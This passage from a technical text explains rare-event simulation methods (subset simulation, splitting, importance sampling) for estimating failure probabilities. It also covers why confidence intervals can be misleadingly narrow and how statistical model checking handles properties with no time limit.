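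They prove that if waiting times have no upper limit, as with exponential distributions, the new function with redrawing gives every state the same distance as counting transitions. Counting transitions, which takes less computation, is then sufficient.

The 2026 experiments compared 13 importance functions on three models, each for 20 minutes with two settings of fixed effort and two of RESTART. Redrawing helped most on the largest model, a fault tree with p of about 2.2 in a hundred million. On a model of two queues in series, redrawing made little difference, but stopping hopeless runs early gave clearly better estimates. The reference values came from 12 hours of plain simulation. At the speed of the 2025 experiment, 12 hours would produce only about three failures for the largest model, so the stated errors may be off by a considerable factor. The comparison between functions is more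 reliable because all of them use the same reference value. Dengler and colleagues note that they have shown the improvements only by experiment and have not proved them.

### Subset simulation

Splitting a run over time cannot help if a single random draw decides whether it fails. In the earlier sensor example, the controller fails when one normally distributed error exceeds 4.75, so before that draw no run is closer to failure than another.

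Subset simulation defines the levels on the random inputs instead. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) attributes it to Siu-Kui Au and James Beck, who developed it to estimate how likely earthquakes are to damage tall buildings and bridges. Their paper appeared in 2001. The analyst treats all the random numbers in a simulation as one list, and calculates a response from the list, such as how far a building sways. Failure means that the response exceeds a limit. A typical calculation goes as follows:

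1. Draw 1,000 input lists from the original distribution and calculate the response for each.
2. Keep the 100 lists with the highest responses, and set the level just below them.
3. Start a Markov chain from each of these 100 lists. At each step, make a small random change to the list, and keep the change only if the response stays above the level and a second random test, based on the inputs' probabilities, accepts it. Otherwise, repeat the old list. Stop when the 100 chains together contain 1,000 lists.
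4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 of the 1,000 lists fail. The estimate is 0.1 to the power of the number of levels, multiplied by the share of the last 1,000 that fail.

For the sensor, the levels lie close to 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26, each ten times rarer than the one before.

The chains must not distort the distribution of the inputs. For normally distributed inputs, Walter uses the move

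new x = (x + 0.3 × W) / √(1 + 0.3²)

where W is a fresh standard normal number. If x has a standard normal distribution, x + 0.3W has variance 1 + 0.3², and dividing by the square root brings the variance back to 1. No second test is then necessary. At the level 3.09, a chain at x = 3.3 proposes values centred on 3.16 and accepts about 60% of them.

The analyst needs to know the distribution of the inputs, but the system that turns them into a response can be a black box. Each change to the list of inputs requires rerunning the simulation from the start.

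### The error of subset simulation

Successive lists in a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. Au and Beck's formula for the relative variance, as Walter gives it, includes a correlation term γ:

(ln p / ln p₀) × (1 − p₀)(1 + γ) / (N p₀)

Here p₀ is the level probability, usually 0.1. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) reports a γ of about 3 with a suitable step size. For N = 1,000 and p of one in a million, the relative error is then about 46%, compared with 23% for independent lists. Subset simulation takes about 5,500 simulations in this case, while plain simulation would need 4.6 million to reach the same 46% error.

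The step size matters because very small steps barely move the chain, while the algorithm rejects most large steps and repeats the old list. *Rare Event Simulation* suggests a step size at which the algorithm accepts 30% to 50% of steps. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) aims for 44%.

Walter reduces the correlation by making 20 moves for every new list and keeping only the last. This multiplies the computation by 20, and Walter finds that the method then needs less computation than plain simulation only when p is below about one in a thousand. In the idealised setting, where an exact draw takes no more computation than an ordinary run, adaptive splitting is already more efficient when p is about 0.15.

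The estimate also has a small bias. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) says it is proportional to 1/N and attributes it to the correlated samples and to choosing the levels from the data. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* adds that a bias remains even when the samples are independent, but this depends on how the algorithm sets the level. Bréhier and colleagues' theorem shows that the bias disappears if the level is exactly the highest discarded response. Many programs set it halfway between that response and the lowest one they keep, which raises the estimate by roughly half a percent per level when N is 1,000. The total over five levels is about 2.5%, which is small compared with an error of 46%.

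### Noise in the inputs of neural networks

Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often random noise in an input, such as an image, makes a neural network violate a specified requirement. Markov chain moves change the noise a little at a time. For an image classifier, the importance function can be the network's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one, so the network misclassifies the image when this difference is above zero.

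Formal verification of a neural network establishes whether any input in a given region breaks the requirement. Webb and colleagues' method estimates the share of inputs that break it, and they applied the method to larger networks than formal verification could handle at the time. Any violation the method finds proves that the network can break the requirement, but if it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate.

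Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) used the approach to test whether the failure probability is below a limit, with error guarantees for a finite number of samples. Tit and Furon (2023) used the network's gradients, which measure how the output changes with each input, to reach failures with fewer evaluations.

All these estimates are for random noise. A network that misclassifies one noisy image in a billion may still be easy to fool if an attacker searches for such images.

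## Why rare-event methods can report intervals that are too narrow

In the earlier sensor example, a controller failed when a standard normal error exceeded 4.75, and importance sampling estimated the failure probability from about 2,100 runs. Suppose the controller also fails when the error falls below −4.5, and the analyst does not know this. She shifts the mean to 4.75 as before and simulates 10,000 runs. About half of them fail, all with errors above 4.75. The estimate is about 1.02 in a million, with a 95% normal interval from 0.97 to 1.06 in a million.

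The true failure probability p is 4.4 in a million, of which errors above 4.75 contribute 1.0 in a million and errors below −4.5 contribute 3.4 in a million. The shifted model produces an error below −4.5 only about once in 10^20 runs, so the analyst will almost certainly never see such a failure. In practically every batch, her interval lies near 1.0 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about four.

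### The run that would reveal the error

The estimate is still unbiased because runs below −4.5, though extremely rare, have weights of at least 1.5 × 10^14 and on average add the missing 3.4 in a million. These runs also account for almost all of the variance. The true relative variance per run is about 2 × 10^20, compared with 230,000 for plain simulation, but the analyst's estimate from the runs she sees is 5.4. She estimates the mean and the variance from the same runs, so when none of them falls below −4.5, both estimates are too low and the interval is too narrow.

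A different calculation on the same data cannot fix this. Suppose a second controller fails only above 4.75, and the analyst simulates both controllers with the same random numbers. The failures and weights are identical in all but about one batch in 10^16. When they are identical, any check she computes from them gives the same result for both controllers, although her interval is right for one and wrong for the other.

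An interval can also be too narrow when there is only one failure region. When the proposal's mean is shifted too far, to 9.5, half of the batches of 10,000 runs give an estimate below about 2% of p, and the normal interval lies entirely below p in roughly 85% of batches.

### Counterexamples from 1997

The standard method for choosing a proposal comes from large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. The method tilts the model towards the most likely way for the event to occur. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) gave examples in which this method provably performs badly. The estimator's variance can shrink more slowly than that of plain simulation, grow as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite. In all their examples, the event can occur in more than one way, and the method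 doesn't account for the less likely ones.

In one example, the rare event is that the average of m independent random numbers, each with mean 0.5, is at least 1.5 (the upper route) or at most −1.5 (the lower route). The lower route accounts for only 0.8% of the event's probability when m is 10, and for 5 parts in 10^19 when m is 100. But if the proposal is tilted towards the upper route alone, the estimate's second moment grows without limit as m increases, because a run that took the lower route would have an enormous weight. Glasserman and Wang's alternative simulates each route with its own proposal and adds the two estimates.

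Bai and colleagues got almost the same answers from both methods with 10,000 runs. None of ten million runs from the one-sided proposal took the lower route. The huge variance does no visible harm here because the missing route contributes almost nothing to p, whereas in the sensor example it contributes most of p. An analyst who has not found the second route cannot tell which case applies.

Bai and colleagues also simulated a ten-step random walk that is equally likely to cross a limit upwards or downwards, using a proposal that pushes it only upwards. In the rarest case they tested, the estimated probability was 9.4 in a hundred million, with an interval of ±0.6, while the true value was 19 in a hundred million.

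### The sample size and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

The number of runs a proposal needs depends on its distance from the ideal proposal, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The cross-entropy method minimises D, which is the average of ln(weight/p) over the original model's failures. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that about e^D runs are necessary and sufficient for an estimate close to p, if ln(weight) varies little around its average. With far fewer runs, the estimate is very probably too low.

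The table applies this rule to the sensor example. The last column is the number of runs needed for a 10% error at 95% confidence, calculated from the true variance.

| Proposal | e^D | Runs according to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, failure above 4.75 | 1 million | 380 million |
| Mean 4.75, failure above 4.75 | 5 | 2,100 |
| Mean 9.5, failure above 4.75 | 150,000 | 130 million |
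| Mean 4.75, failure above 4.75 or below −4.5 | 2 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^22 |

The two columns measure different things, since e^D gives only the rough number of runs at which the estimate starts to have the right size. Chatterjee and Diaconis add that a sample size based on the variance is often much larger than good performance requires. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) similarly notes that when the variance is infinite, the mean square error is also infinite, but the typical error may still be moderate.

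The condition that ln(weight) varies little fails in the last row. For 23% of the failures, ln(weight/p) is close to 0, and for the other 77% it is close to 46, so the average, 35, is close to neither value. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) does without this condition. It proves that, over a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimate converges to p in relative terms if and only if the weight of a failure drawn from the original model becomes negligible compared with np, where n is the number of runs. In the last row, n must therefore be well above 10^20, which is about 40,000 times e^D. That many runs are enough to reach the second region.

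Chatterjee and Diaconis made an error in their example of a rare event, at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. They put the probability at about 10^−45 and concluded that even the best proposal of its kind needs about 10^28 runs, "still an impossible sample size". The probability is 1.5 × 10^−17, and for a proposal that lands heads 90% of the time, e^D, their theorem's rough estimate of the required number of runs, is about 5. The error does not affect the theorem.

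### Diagnostics that use the same runs

The analyst cannot calculate D without knowing how the original model fails, which is what she is trying to find out. Analysts often estimate the variance from the runs instead and stop once the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is flawed. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is very likely to be below the tolerance, whatever the original model and the proposal. The problem may need arbitrarily more runs than that. Their bound on this sample size is about 2 × 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle but has little bearing on batches of ordinary size.

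In one practical example, each sample was 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The goal was to estimate the total probability of all outcomes, which is 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for every sample size up to a million, but the actual error showed that this was misleading.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest trusting the estimate only if the heaviest run's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated batches, is below, say, 1%. They expect this test to work in many natural cases, but they also describe one where it passes although the estimate is unreliable. In that case, the original model puts half its probability on one of N outcomes, where N is large, and the proposal treats all N as equally likely. Until the number of runs approaches N, all the observed weights are equal and the test passes. The sensor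 example has the same structure. The heaviest failing run supplies about 0.12% of the failing runs' total weight, so the test passes again.

Runs from a different distribution are more informative. In a million plain runs, the analyst would expect 3.4 failures below −4.5 and would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. A million runs is far fewer than the 380 million that plain simulation needs for a precise estimate. But this check works only because the missing route is more likely than the known one. If the missing route had a probability of one in a hundred million, a million plain runs would almost certainly miss it.

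### The same problem in multilevel splitting

Splitting never gives a run an enormous weight for taking an unlikely route, but an importance function that favours the wrong route has a similar effect. Suppose the robot can collide with the janitor in two ways:

- It comes closer and closer until it hits him. This has a probability of one in a million, and the importance function divides it into six levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each.
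- A fault at the start of the run makes it hit him without any earlier near-miss. This has a probability of 3.4 in a million.

With 10,000 runs per stage, there is a 97% chance that no run collides in the second way, by going straight from the start to a collision. The estimate is then about one in a million, and the usual variance formula gives an interval of ±14%. In the other 3% of calculations, at least one run does collide this way, and the estimate is about a hundred in a million. The estimate is again right on average, but it is far too low in 97% of calculations.

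Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that the levels have to follow the most likely path to the rare event, and that even then the method is often not asymptotically efficient.

Splitting has the further problem that many runs descend from the same few original runs. With six levels, 1,000 runs per stage and a conditional probability of 0.1 at each level, about 100 runs fail in the last stage. They descend from only about 27 of the 1,000 original runs, even if all runs at a level are equally likely to go on to fail.

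If the runs that reach a level differ in their chances of going on to the rare event, the error can be much larger than the formula suggests. Suppose 100 runs reach the first level, but only one in a hundred such runs can go on to a collision, because the janitor has to be walking towards the robot. On average, one of the 100 runs can do so. In 37% of calculations none can, and the estimate is zero. If three can, the estimate is about three times the true probability p. The relative error from this source alone is 100%, and making more copies at later stages does not reduce it. Intervals that treat the runs of each stage as independent leave out this error, as does the Poisson interval for adaptive splitting.

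### Upper bounds that depend on a proof

The finite-sample bound that Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues use is sound if the analyst knows a maximum weight for failing runs. In the sensor example, 0.0000126 is the correct maximum for errors above 4.75, and with 10,000 runs it gives an upper bound of about 1.09 in a million. This bound is too low because failures below −4.5 can have weights above 10^14. The proof of the maximum has to cover every way the system can fail, including ways the analyst has not thought of.

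The defensive mixture draws some of its runs from the original model, which limits the weights without such knowledge. The resulting confidence bound is sound, but for rare failures it is looser than the bound from the same number of plain runs.

A better mixture cannot solve this. If we divide the original model's possible runs into a million groups, each with a probability of one in a million, any proposal must give at least one group a probability of one in a million or less. If the controller fails only in that group, a run from the proposal is no more likely to find a failure than a plain run. An analyst who knows nothing about where failures lie therefore needs about three million runs to show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, whatever proposal she fixes in advance. Importance sampling can give a sound upper bound with fewer runs only if she can prove something about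 where failures lie.

Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012), in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, obtain such a proof by coupling the original chain with a smaller, simplified one. They point out that other importance sampling methods cannot give a reliable interval because the distribution of the weighted results is unknown. They believe their method was the first to give a true confidence interval.

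Their main example has two queues, one after the other. The failure is that the total number of waiting clients reaches a limit before both queues are empty. In the simplified model, the second queue holds at most R clients, and any others have to wait in the first. This makes an overflow more likely, and leaves few enough states for ordinary model checking. Let u(s) be the simplified model's probability of failing from the state that corresponds to s. The method requires that

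the average of u after one step of the full model ≤ u before that step

in every state of the full model. The proposal multiplies the probability of each step from s to t by u(t)/u(s). The inequality ensures that these new probabilities add up to at most one, and whatever is left over goes to a state in which the run ends without failure.

As in Path-ZVA, the factors along a failing run cancel, but here the weight is always exactly c, the value of u at the start, so each run contributes either 0 or c. A simulated run fails with probability p/c, and the Clopper–Pearson interval applies to that probability. Suppose c is 5 in a million and 2,000 of 10,000 runs fail. The interval for p/c is 19.2% to 20.8%, and multiplying by c gives a sound interval for p of 0.96 to 1.04 in a million. If c is a poor approximation of p, the interval is wider but still sound.

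The analyst has to prove the inequality for every state. Barbot and colleagues derive it from a coupling, in which two copies of the simplified model run together and the copy that starts closer to overflow always stays at least as close as the other. They did these proofs by hand and suggest that theorem provers could do them instead. The simulator can check the inequality only in the states it visits.

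Barbot and colleagues estimate time savings of up to a factor of 10^120, which is possible only because plain simulation would take extremely long for the rarest events. A more serious limit is the need to find a small model that is provably at least as likely to fail as the full one from every state. This is feasible for queues, where more clients always mean a higher risk of failure, but a self-driving truck's states have no such simple order.

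### Precautions that do not give an upper bound

The analyst can clip the weights by replacing every weight above a chosen limit B with B. The contributions then lie between 0 and B, so the methods for bounded losses give a sound interval for their mean. Clipping can only lower the mean, so the lower end of the interval is also a sound lower bound on p. In the sensor example, B = 0.0000126 gives a correct lower bound of about 0.94 in a million.

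For an outer interval, whose upper end is also sound, she has to add a bound on what the clipping removed. That amount is at most the original model's probability of a failure whose weight exceeds B. A run's original probability is its proposal probability times its weight, so the original model's runs with weights of B or less have a total probability of at most B. Over 99.99% of the original model's runs therefore have weights above B, and she would have to prove that hardly any of them fail. This takes the same knowledge as establishing a maximum weight.

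Independent replications of a splitting calculation, each run from the start, give estimates whose spread includes the error from shared ancestors. Whatever the distribution of the estimates, the range of six of them contains its median with about 97% probability. But the median can be far below the true probability p. In the sensor example, six batches of 10,000 runs agree to within a few percent, and all six are too low by a factor of four. Replications are more useful if they use different proposals or importance functions, because these may not all miss the same route to the rare event.

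The usual efficiency criteria are based on variance, so a proposal fails them if it neglects a less likely route, even one that hardly matters. Bai and colleagues propose a criterion that ignores variance. An estimate is probabilistically efficient if it is close to p with high probability and the number of runs grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. The relative error must go to zero in the strong version, but only has to stay below 100% in the weak version.

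Bai and colleagues prove that, under standard large deviations assumptions, a proposal aimed only at the single most likely failure point meets the strong version of their criterion. If several points are equally likely, the proposal has to include them all. For the random walk that could cross the limit in either direction, a proposal aimed at one side met only the weak version, which allows an estimate of half the true value. They intend the criterion for problems where finding all the important points takes too much computation, and consider the older criteria safer for other problems.

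The theorem applies as p approaches zero and requires a moderate number of runs. With too many, a run eventually hits a neglected region and the estimate jumps. Bai and colleagues also warn that the limit can be a poor guide to a particular problem. If a system fails above 4 or below −4.04 and the proposal is aimed at 4, a thousand runs almost never reach the lower region, and the estimate is 46% too low. The theorem does not cover the sensor example, because the region that the analyst found is not the most likely one.

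They also measured coverage on the neural network that reads handwritten digits, using 10 billion plain runs as the reference. With 10,000 runs aimed at the most likely misreading, the 95% normal interval contained the reference value in only 87% to 89% of repetitions at three of the four noise levels, and in 95% at the lowest. A wider interval, which adds a term for the largest weight expected near the chosen point, contained it in at least 98% of repetitions. But that term does not limit the weights of failures elsewhere, so the interval's guarantee holds only in the limit as the probability of failure approaches zero.

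## Properties without a time limit and runs that never end

A collision during a simulated run violates the property "no collision, ever", but a run without one leaves the property undecided, however long the run is, because a collision could happen later. A batch of finite runs can still give a lower bound on the probability of an eventual collision. An upper bound requires knowledge of the model beyond the runs themselves.

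### A fault too rare to notice

Suppose that a fault makes the robot collide with the janitor at each step with probability one in a billion. Over 1,000 steps, the failure probability is about one in a million. Over 693 million steps, or 22 years at one step per second, it is one half. Without a time limit it is 1, because 1 − (1 − 10^−9)^t approaches 1 as the number of steps t grows. A second robot without the fault never collides, but a batch of 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each has a 99.9% chance of showing no collision for the first robot either.

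Longer simulation does not remove the problem. As with unlimited losses, different models can produce almost the same data. Suppose a method for 95% intervals finishes within N steps in 99.99% of repetitions on the robot without the fault. A fault that causes a collision with probability 0.0001/N per step will cause one within N steps in at most one repetition in 10,000, so the method almost always reports the same interval for both robots. If the method is sound, that interval must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 in about 90% of repetitions.

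Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the same point with a coin. Someone who keeps tossing it will eventually get heads unless the probability of heads is zero, but she can't tell from any finite series of tails whether it is zero. Kueffner and colleagues state that a guarantee would be possible if we knew either which transitions the model allows or a positive lower limit on the probability of every allowed transition. This limit, p_min, rules out faults of arbitrarily small probability.

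An analyst who can name a service life can use it as the time limit instead, although the runs may become very long. Ten years at one step per second is 315 million steps, and the faulty robot collides within that time with probability 27%.

### Runs cut off at a time limit

A robot that collides within 10,000 steps collides eventually, so the probability of a collision within 10,000 steps is at most the probability of a collision at any time. A sound lower bound on the first probability is therefore also a sound lower bound on the second. Raising the step limit brings the two probabilities closer together.

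An upper bound has to allow for the runs that have not failed yet. This is easy in models where the robot can reach a state that it never leaves, such as being docked and switched off. Budde and colleagues observe that most verification models are built this way, so their tool MODES assumes that a run without a time limit ends either at the goal or in a single state that it cannot leave.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 runs collide within 10,000 steps, 950 dock for good, and 20 are still moving. The analyst calculates the lower limit as if none of the 20 undecided runs ever collided, and the upper limit as if all of them did. The 95% Clopper–Pearson limits are then 0.020, from 30 collisions, and 0.065, from 50. This interval is sound, but its width never falls below the probability that a run is undecided at the cut-off.

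*Unbounded-2-bounded* automates the choice of the cut-off. Its first phase looks for a time limit that suits the system and the property, and its second estimates the probability within that limit. If a large share of a model's runs stay undecided indefinitely, only knowledge of the model's structure can show that a cut-off is late enough.

### Stopping at random

In *Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until*, Younes, Clarke and Zuliani (2010) propose a method in which the simulator stops the run with a small probability p_term after each step, so that every run eventually ends. The probability that a run has not been stopped before step t is (1 − p_term)^t, so the analyst gives a run that fails at step t the weight 1/(1 − p_term)^t. As in importance sampling, the average of the weighted results is then an unbiased estimate. The method does not rely on any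 particular structure of the model.

The difficulty is the size of the weights, which grow with t. Suppose that a robot waits in a corridor and leaves it with probability 0.01 at each step. When it leaves, it collides half the time and docks half the time, so p is 0.5. The probability that it is still in the corridor shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step. The mean of the squared results is

0.005 / ((1 − p_term) − 0.99)

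if p_term is below 0.01. With p_term = 0.001, this gives a variance of 0.31 per run, close to the 0.25 of runs that continue to the end. With p_term = 0.01 or more, the variance is infinite. At p_term = 0.02, only about one run in 1,000 fails after step 170 and enters the estimate, although 18% of the model's failures happen that late. The usual estimate is then too low.

The number 0.99 is the chain's second eigenvalue, which measures how quickly the share of undecided runs shrinks. The method works only if p_term is smaller than 1 minus this eigenvalue. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, object that computing the eigenvalue is as hard as the original verification problem, and that the guarantee holds only in the limit of many runs. Even with a suitable p_term, the weights are unbounded, so the analyst cannot use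 the sound intervals for bounded outcomes without knowing more about the model.

They also show that guessing p_term can fail. In one chain with only 41 states, runs last about 2.2 million steps on average. With p_term = 0.001, the method gave a wrong answer, and with 0.0001 and 0.00001 it had not finished after 15 minutes.

### Knowing the transitions, or only the number of states

The other method of Younes, Clarke and Zuliani requires knowing which transitions the chain allows (its topology), but not their probabilities. The software first finds all states from which failure is unreachable, then simulates each run until it fails or enters one of these states. In a finite chain, one or the other happens with probability 1, so every run yields a correct yes or no and the usual bounds apply.

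This works well when the software can store the set of safe states in compressed form, but the search can take longer than everything else. On a leader election protocol that Daca and colleagues tested, the search took 530 of the 537 seconds.

With less knowledge, the analyst can calculate a run length that is certainly long enough. Suppose she knows that the chain has at most m states and that every possible transition has probability at least p_min. From any state that can still lead to failure, some path of at most m steps does so, and its probability is at least p_min^m. If we divide a run into episodes of m steps, a run that can still fail does so in the next episode with at least this probability. The chance that a run has not failed after q episodes but still could is therefore at most

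(1 − p_min^m)^q

For five states and p_min = 0.05, p_min^m is about one in 3.2 million. Reducing the chance to 1% takes 14.7 million episodes, or 74 million steps per run, for a chain small enough to solve by hand. For an expected loss in such a chain, Budde and colleagues calculated a run length of more than 100 million episodes, or 500 million steps.

The formula covers the worst case, in which failure lies at the end of the longest possible path and each step has the smallest possible probability. Some chains are nearly that bad, so nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the chain. In most chains, though, runs settle long before the calculated length. Daca and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it timed out even on their smallest benchmarks. Kueffner and colleagues report a similar problem for Markov decision processes, where a method that relies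 on such limits needs an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples.

### Perfect simulation for long-run behaviour

Some questions without a time limit concern the long-run share of time a system spends in some condition, such as having a full queue. If the chain is ergodic, meaning that every state can reach every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period, this share does not depend on the starting state. An analyst could simulate the chain for a long time and then record its state, but would not know how long is enough.

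El Rabih, Gorgo and colleagues, in *Steady-state property verification*, use coupling from the past, a technique by James Propp and David Wilson that removes this uncertainty. The simulator starts one run from every possible state at some time in the past and drives all of them with the same random numbers. If they have all merged by time 0, the state at time 0 does not depend on where a run started. A run with an infinitely long past would be in the same state, so that state has exactly the long-run distribution. If they have not merged, the simulator starts twice as far back and reuses the random numbers it has already drawn for the later steps.

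Starting at time 0 and waiting for the runs to merge would give wrong results. For example, a chain with two states, A and B, might move from A to either state with probability one half and always move from B to A. Two runs that start in different states can only merge in A, so the state recorded when they merge is always A, even though in the long run the chain spends a third of its time in B.

Simulating a run from every state is impossible for a large model, but many queueing networks need only two runs, one starting empty and one starting full. With the same arrivals and departures, a network that starts with more clients never ends up with fewer, so all other runs stay between these two. The simulator can stop as soon as the property being checked holds in both runs or fails in both. For example, the last queue is rarely full, so a check of whether it is full usually ends after a short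 time. Each repetition gives an independent and exact yes or no. El Rabih and colleagues report that the approach can handle very large models.

Runs of an ergodic chain eventually visit every state, so if any state counts as a failure, the failure probability is 1. The robot's chain is not ergodic, because a collision is final. According to Legay and Delahaye, Nihal Pekergin's work with perfect simulation also covered properties of the form "A until B" without a time limit. In her experiments, her method was faster than an earlier one by Koushik Sen and others, which added extra probabilities to the model. Daca and colleagues note that later researchers found the earlier method incorrect.

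### Recognising a bottom component from inside a run

Every run of a finite chain eventually enters a bottom component, a set of states that can all reach one another and that a run never leaves. The run then visits all of the component's states again and again. If none of them is a failure, the run can never fail and the simulator can stop it. Daca and colleagues devised a way to detect from the run itself that it has entered a bottom component, knowing only p_min about the chain.

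Suppose that a run has been moving between two states, t and u, for a while. It may be trapped there, or there may be a rare transition from u to a collision. In their example, that transition would change the probability of eventually reaching the state in question from 0.5 to 1. If such a transition exists, the run takes it with probability at least p_min on each visit to u. The probability that it misses the transition k times is therefore at most

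(1 − p_min)^k

With p_min = 0.01, this is 0.66% after 500 visits to each state, so the simulator can stop the run with more than 99% confidence that t and u form a bottom component. The calculation does not depend on the rest of the chain, however many states it has.

In general, the simulator records the states the run has visited and the transitions it has taken. A candidate is a set of states that the run has entered and not yet left, and in which every state can be reached from every other through observed transitions. If the run leaves the set, the simulator drops the candidate and looks for a new one.

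### Why the required number of visits has to rise

A run can produce many false candidates before it reaches a real bottom component. If each had a 1% chance of passing the test, a run with 100 false candidates could stop too early with probability up to 63%. The analyst does not know how many there will be, because that depends on the number of states.

The algorithm therefore splits the error probability δ of a single run among the candidates. The first gets δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, so that the total is δ however many appear. The i-th candidate must then pass with

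k = (i + log₂(1/δ)) / log₂(1/(1 − p_min))

visits to each of its states. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first candidate needs 757 visits and each later one needs 69 more. Such rapidly shrinking shares are a poor choice for confidence intervals with many looks, but here they add only a fixed number of visits per candidate.

The count begins only once the set has become a candidate, because the run's earlier moves helped to select it. Using those moves as evidence too would repeat the mistake of the company that reports only its best designs.

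The algorithm reports a failure only if the run has actually failed, but it can be wrong, with probability at most δ, when it reports that a run can never fail. The expected share of runs reported as failures is therefore between p − δ and p, where p is the true failure probability. Daca and colleagues pass these verdicts to Wald's sequential test with a slightly narrower indifference region. Adding δ to the Clopper–Pearson upper bound gives an upper bound on p. After three million runs without a failure and with δ = 10^−8, this bound is 1.01 in a million. For p_min = 0.01, such a small δ raises the number of visits required for the first candidate only from 757 to about 1,900.

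The required number of visits is proportional to 1/p_min, which is a serious limitation for rare faults. If a fault has a one-in-a-billion chance per step, p_min must be no larger than one in a billion to cover it, and 99% confidence then takes 4.6 billion visits to every state of the candidate. Models with continuous noise are worse still, because their runs may never form a candidate. A simulated truck, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed.

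### Results on benchmark models

Daca and colleagues compared their algorithm with random termination, the search for safe states, and PRISM's exhaustive method. Each test allowed 1% error on either side and an indifference region of 0.01 above and below the threshold. The table gives average times in seconds, and a dash means that the method exceeded the limit of 15 minutes or 5 gigabytes of memory.

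| Model | States | Bottom-component detection | Random termination | Search for safe states | PRISM, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | 569,000 | 3.8 | 50 | 284 | 261 |
| Fault-tolerant circuit | 67 million | 6.8 | 370 | 148 | – |
| Contract signing | 1.7 × 10^15 | 31 | – | – | – |
| Robot and janitor | at least 250,000 | 5.8 | 109 | – | – |
| Herman's protocol | 10 billion | 570 | – | 505 | 1.4 |
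| Two rings of 500 states | 6,002 | 431 | 219 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Chain with very long runs | 41 | – | – | 514 | 2.0 |

The algorithm did best on huge models with small bottom components that runs reach quickly. Runs were much longer when the components were large. On the two rings, a run took about 2,500 steps on average with five states per ring, and the whole test took 7.8 seconds. With 500 states per ring, a run took about 178,000 steps, because it had to visit each state many times. The slow sampling on Herman's protocol seems to come from a bug in PRISM's simulator, which affected all the sampling methods.

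The robot and janitor model has bottom components with up to 250,000 states, but the algorithm was still fast because most runs reached the goal, which ends a run immediately, and few entered a component without a goal state. In a safety analysis, the "goal" is a collision. Nearly every run of a good controller avoids it and has to continue until the algorithm has explored a whole bottom component, so the benchmark times are too optimistic for rare failures. The benchmarks also used a precision of 0.01, which required only a few hundred to about 1,300 runs but is too coarse for rare failures.

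The method also handles properties such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again", which no finite run can confirm or refute. Such a property holds if the run's bottom component contains the charger. The algorithm has to explore the whole component before deciding, and it can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a run. On a model of two queues with a bottom component of more than 500,000 states, the algorithm checked simple reachability in 3.4 seconds but timed out on a property of this kind, which PRISM checked in 221 seconds.

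Budde and colleagues decided against using the method in MODES. The simulator has to store the states that a run visits, which can be all the states of the model, and sampling then loses its main advantage of using very little memory. The tests for bottom components also use up part of the allowed error probability.

### Programs with infinitely many states

These guarantees for eventual failure assume a finite chain, but a probabilistic program with an unbounded loop can have infinitely many states. For example, a program might start a counter at 1, add 1 with probability a or subtract 1 otherwise at each step, and stop when the counter reaches 0. If a is at most one half, the program stops with probability 1. If a is larger, it stops with probability (1 − a)/a, and in the runs that don't stop, the counter grows without bound.

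| a | Probability of ever stopping | Expected number of 1,000 runs still going after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.501 | 0.996 | 10 |

The number of unfinished runs varies by about three from batch to batch, so 1,000 runs are too few to distinguish the last two rows. Knowing p_min does not help either, although every transition in this program has a probability of at least 0.4. The only bottom component is the stopped state, and a run that drifts upwards never enters it.

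The runs still give a lower bound on the probability that the program stops, which is 0.986 with 95% confidence if 992 of 1,000 runs have stopped. No batch of runs can raise this bound to 1, because even if all n runs stop, the bound is only about 1 − 3/n by the rule of three. A batch also can't show that some runs never stop, since any unfinished run might still stop later.

For a program without random draws, the question is whether its single run ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can answer this for every program, so the answer has to come from a proof about the particular program.

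### What a proved bound on the tail adds

For a = 0.4, such a proof is short. Let x be the counter, and let c be √1.5, or about 1.22. While the program is running, one step multiplies the expected value of c^x by at most

0.4c + 0.6/c = 0.98

if we count a stopped run as zero. The value starts at c, and it is at least c in every run that is still going, because x is then at least 1. The probability that the program is still running after t steps is therefore at most 0.98^t. (The exact factor is 0.9798.)

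Since this bound approaches zero, the program is certain to stop, which no amount of sampling could have established. The analyst can also use the bound to decide where to cut off the runs. After 1,000 steps, the probability that a run is still going is at most 1.4 in a billion. She can estimate the probability of a failure within 1,000 steps and add 1.4 in a billion to the upper confidence limit. The sum is a sound upper bound on the probability of any failure while the program runs. Because the 1.4 in a billion is proved, including it does not increase her error probability.

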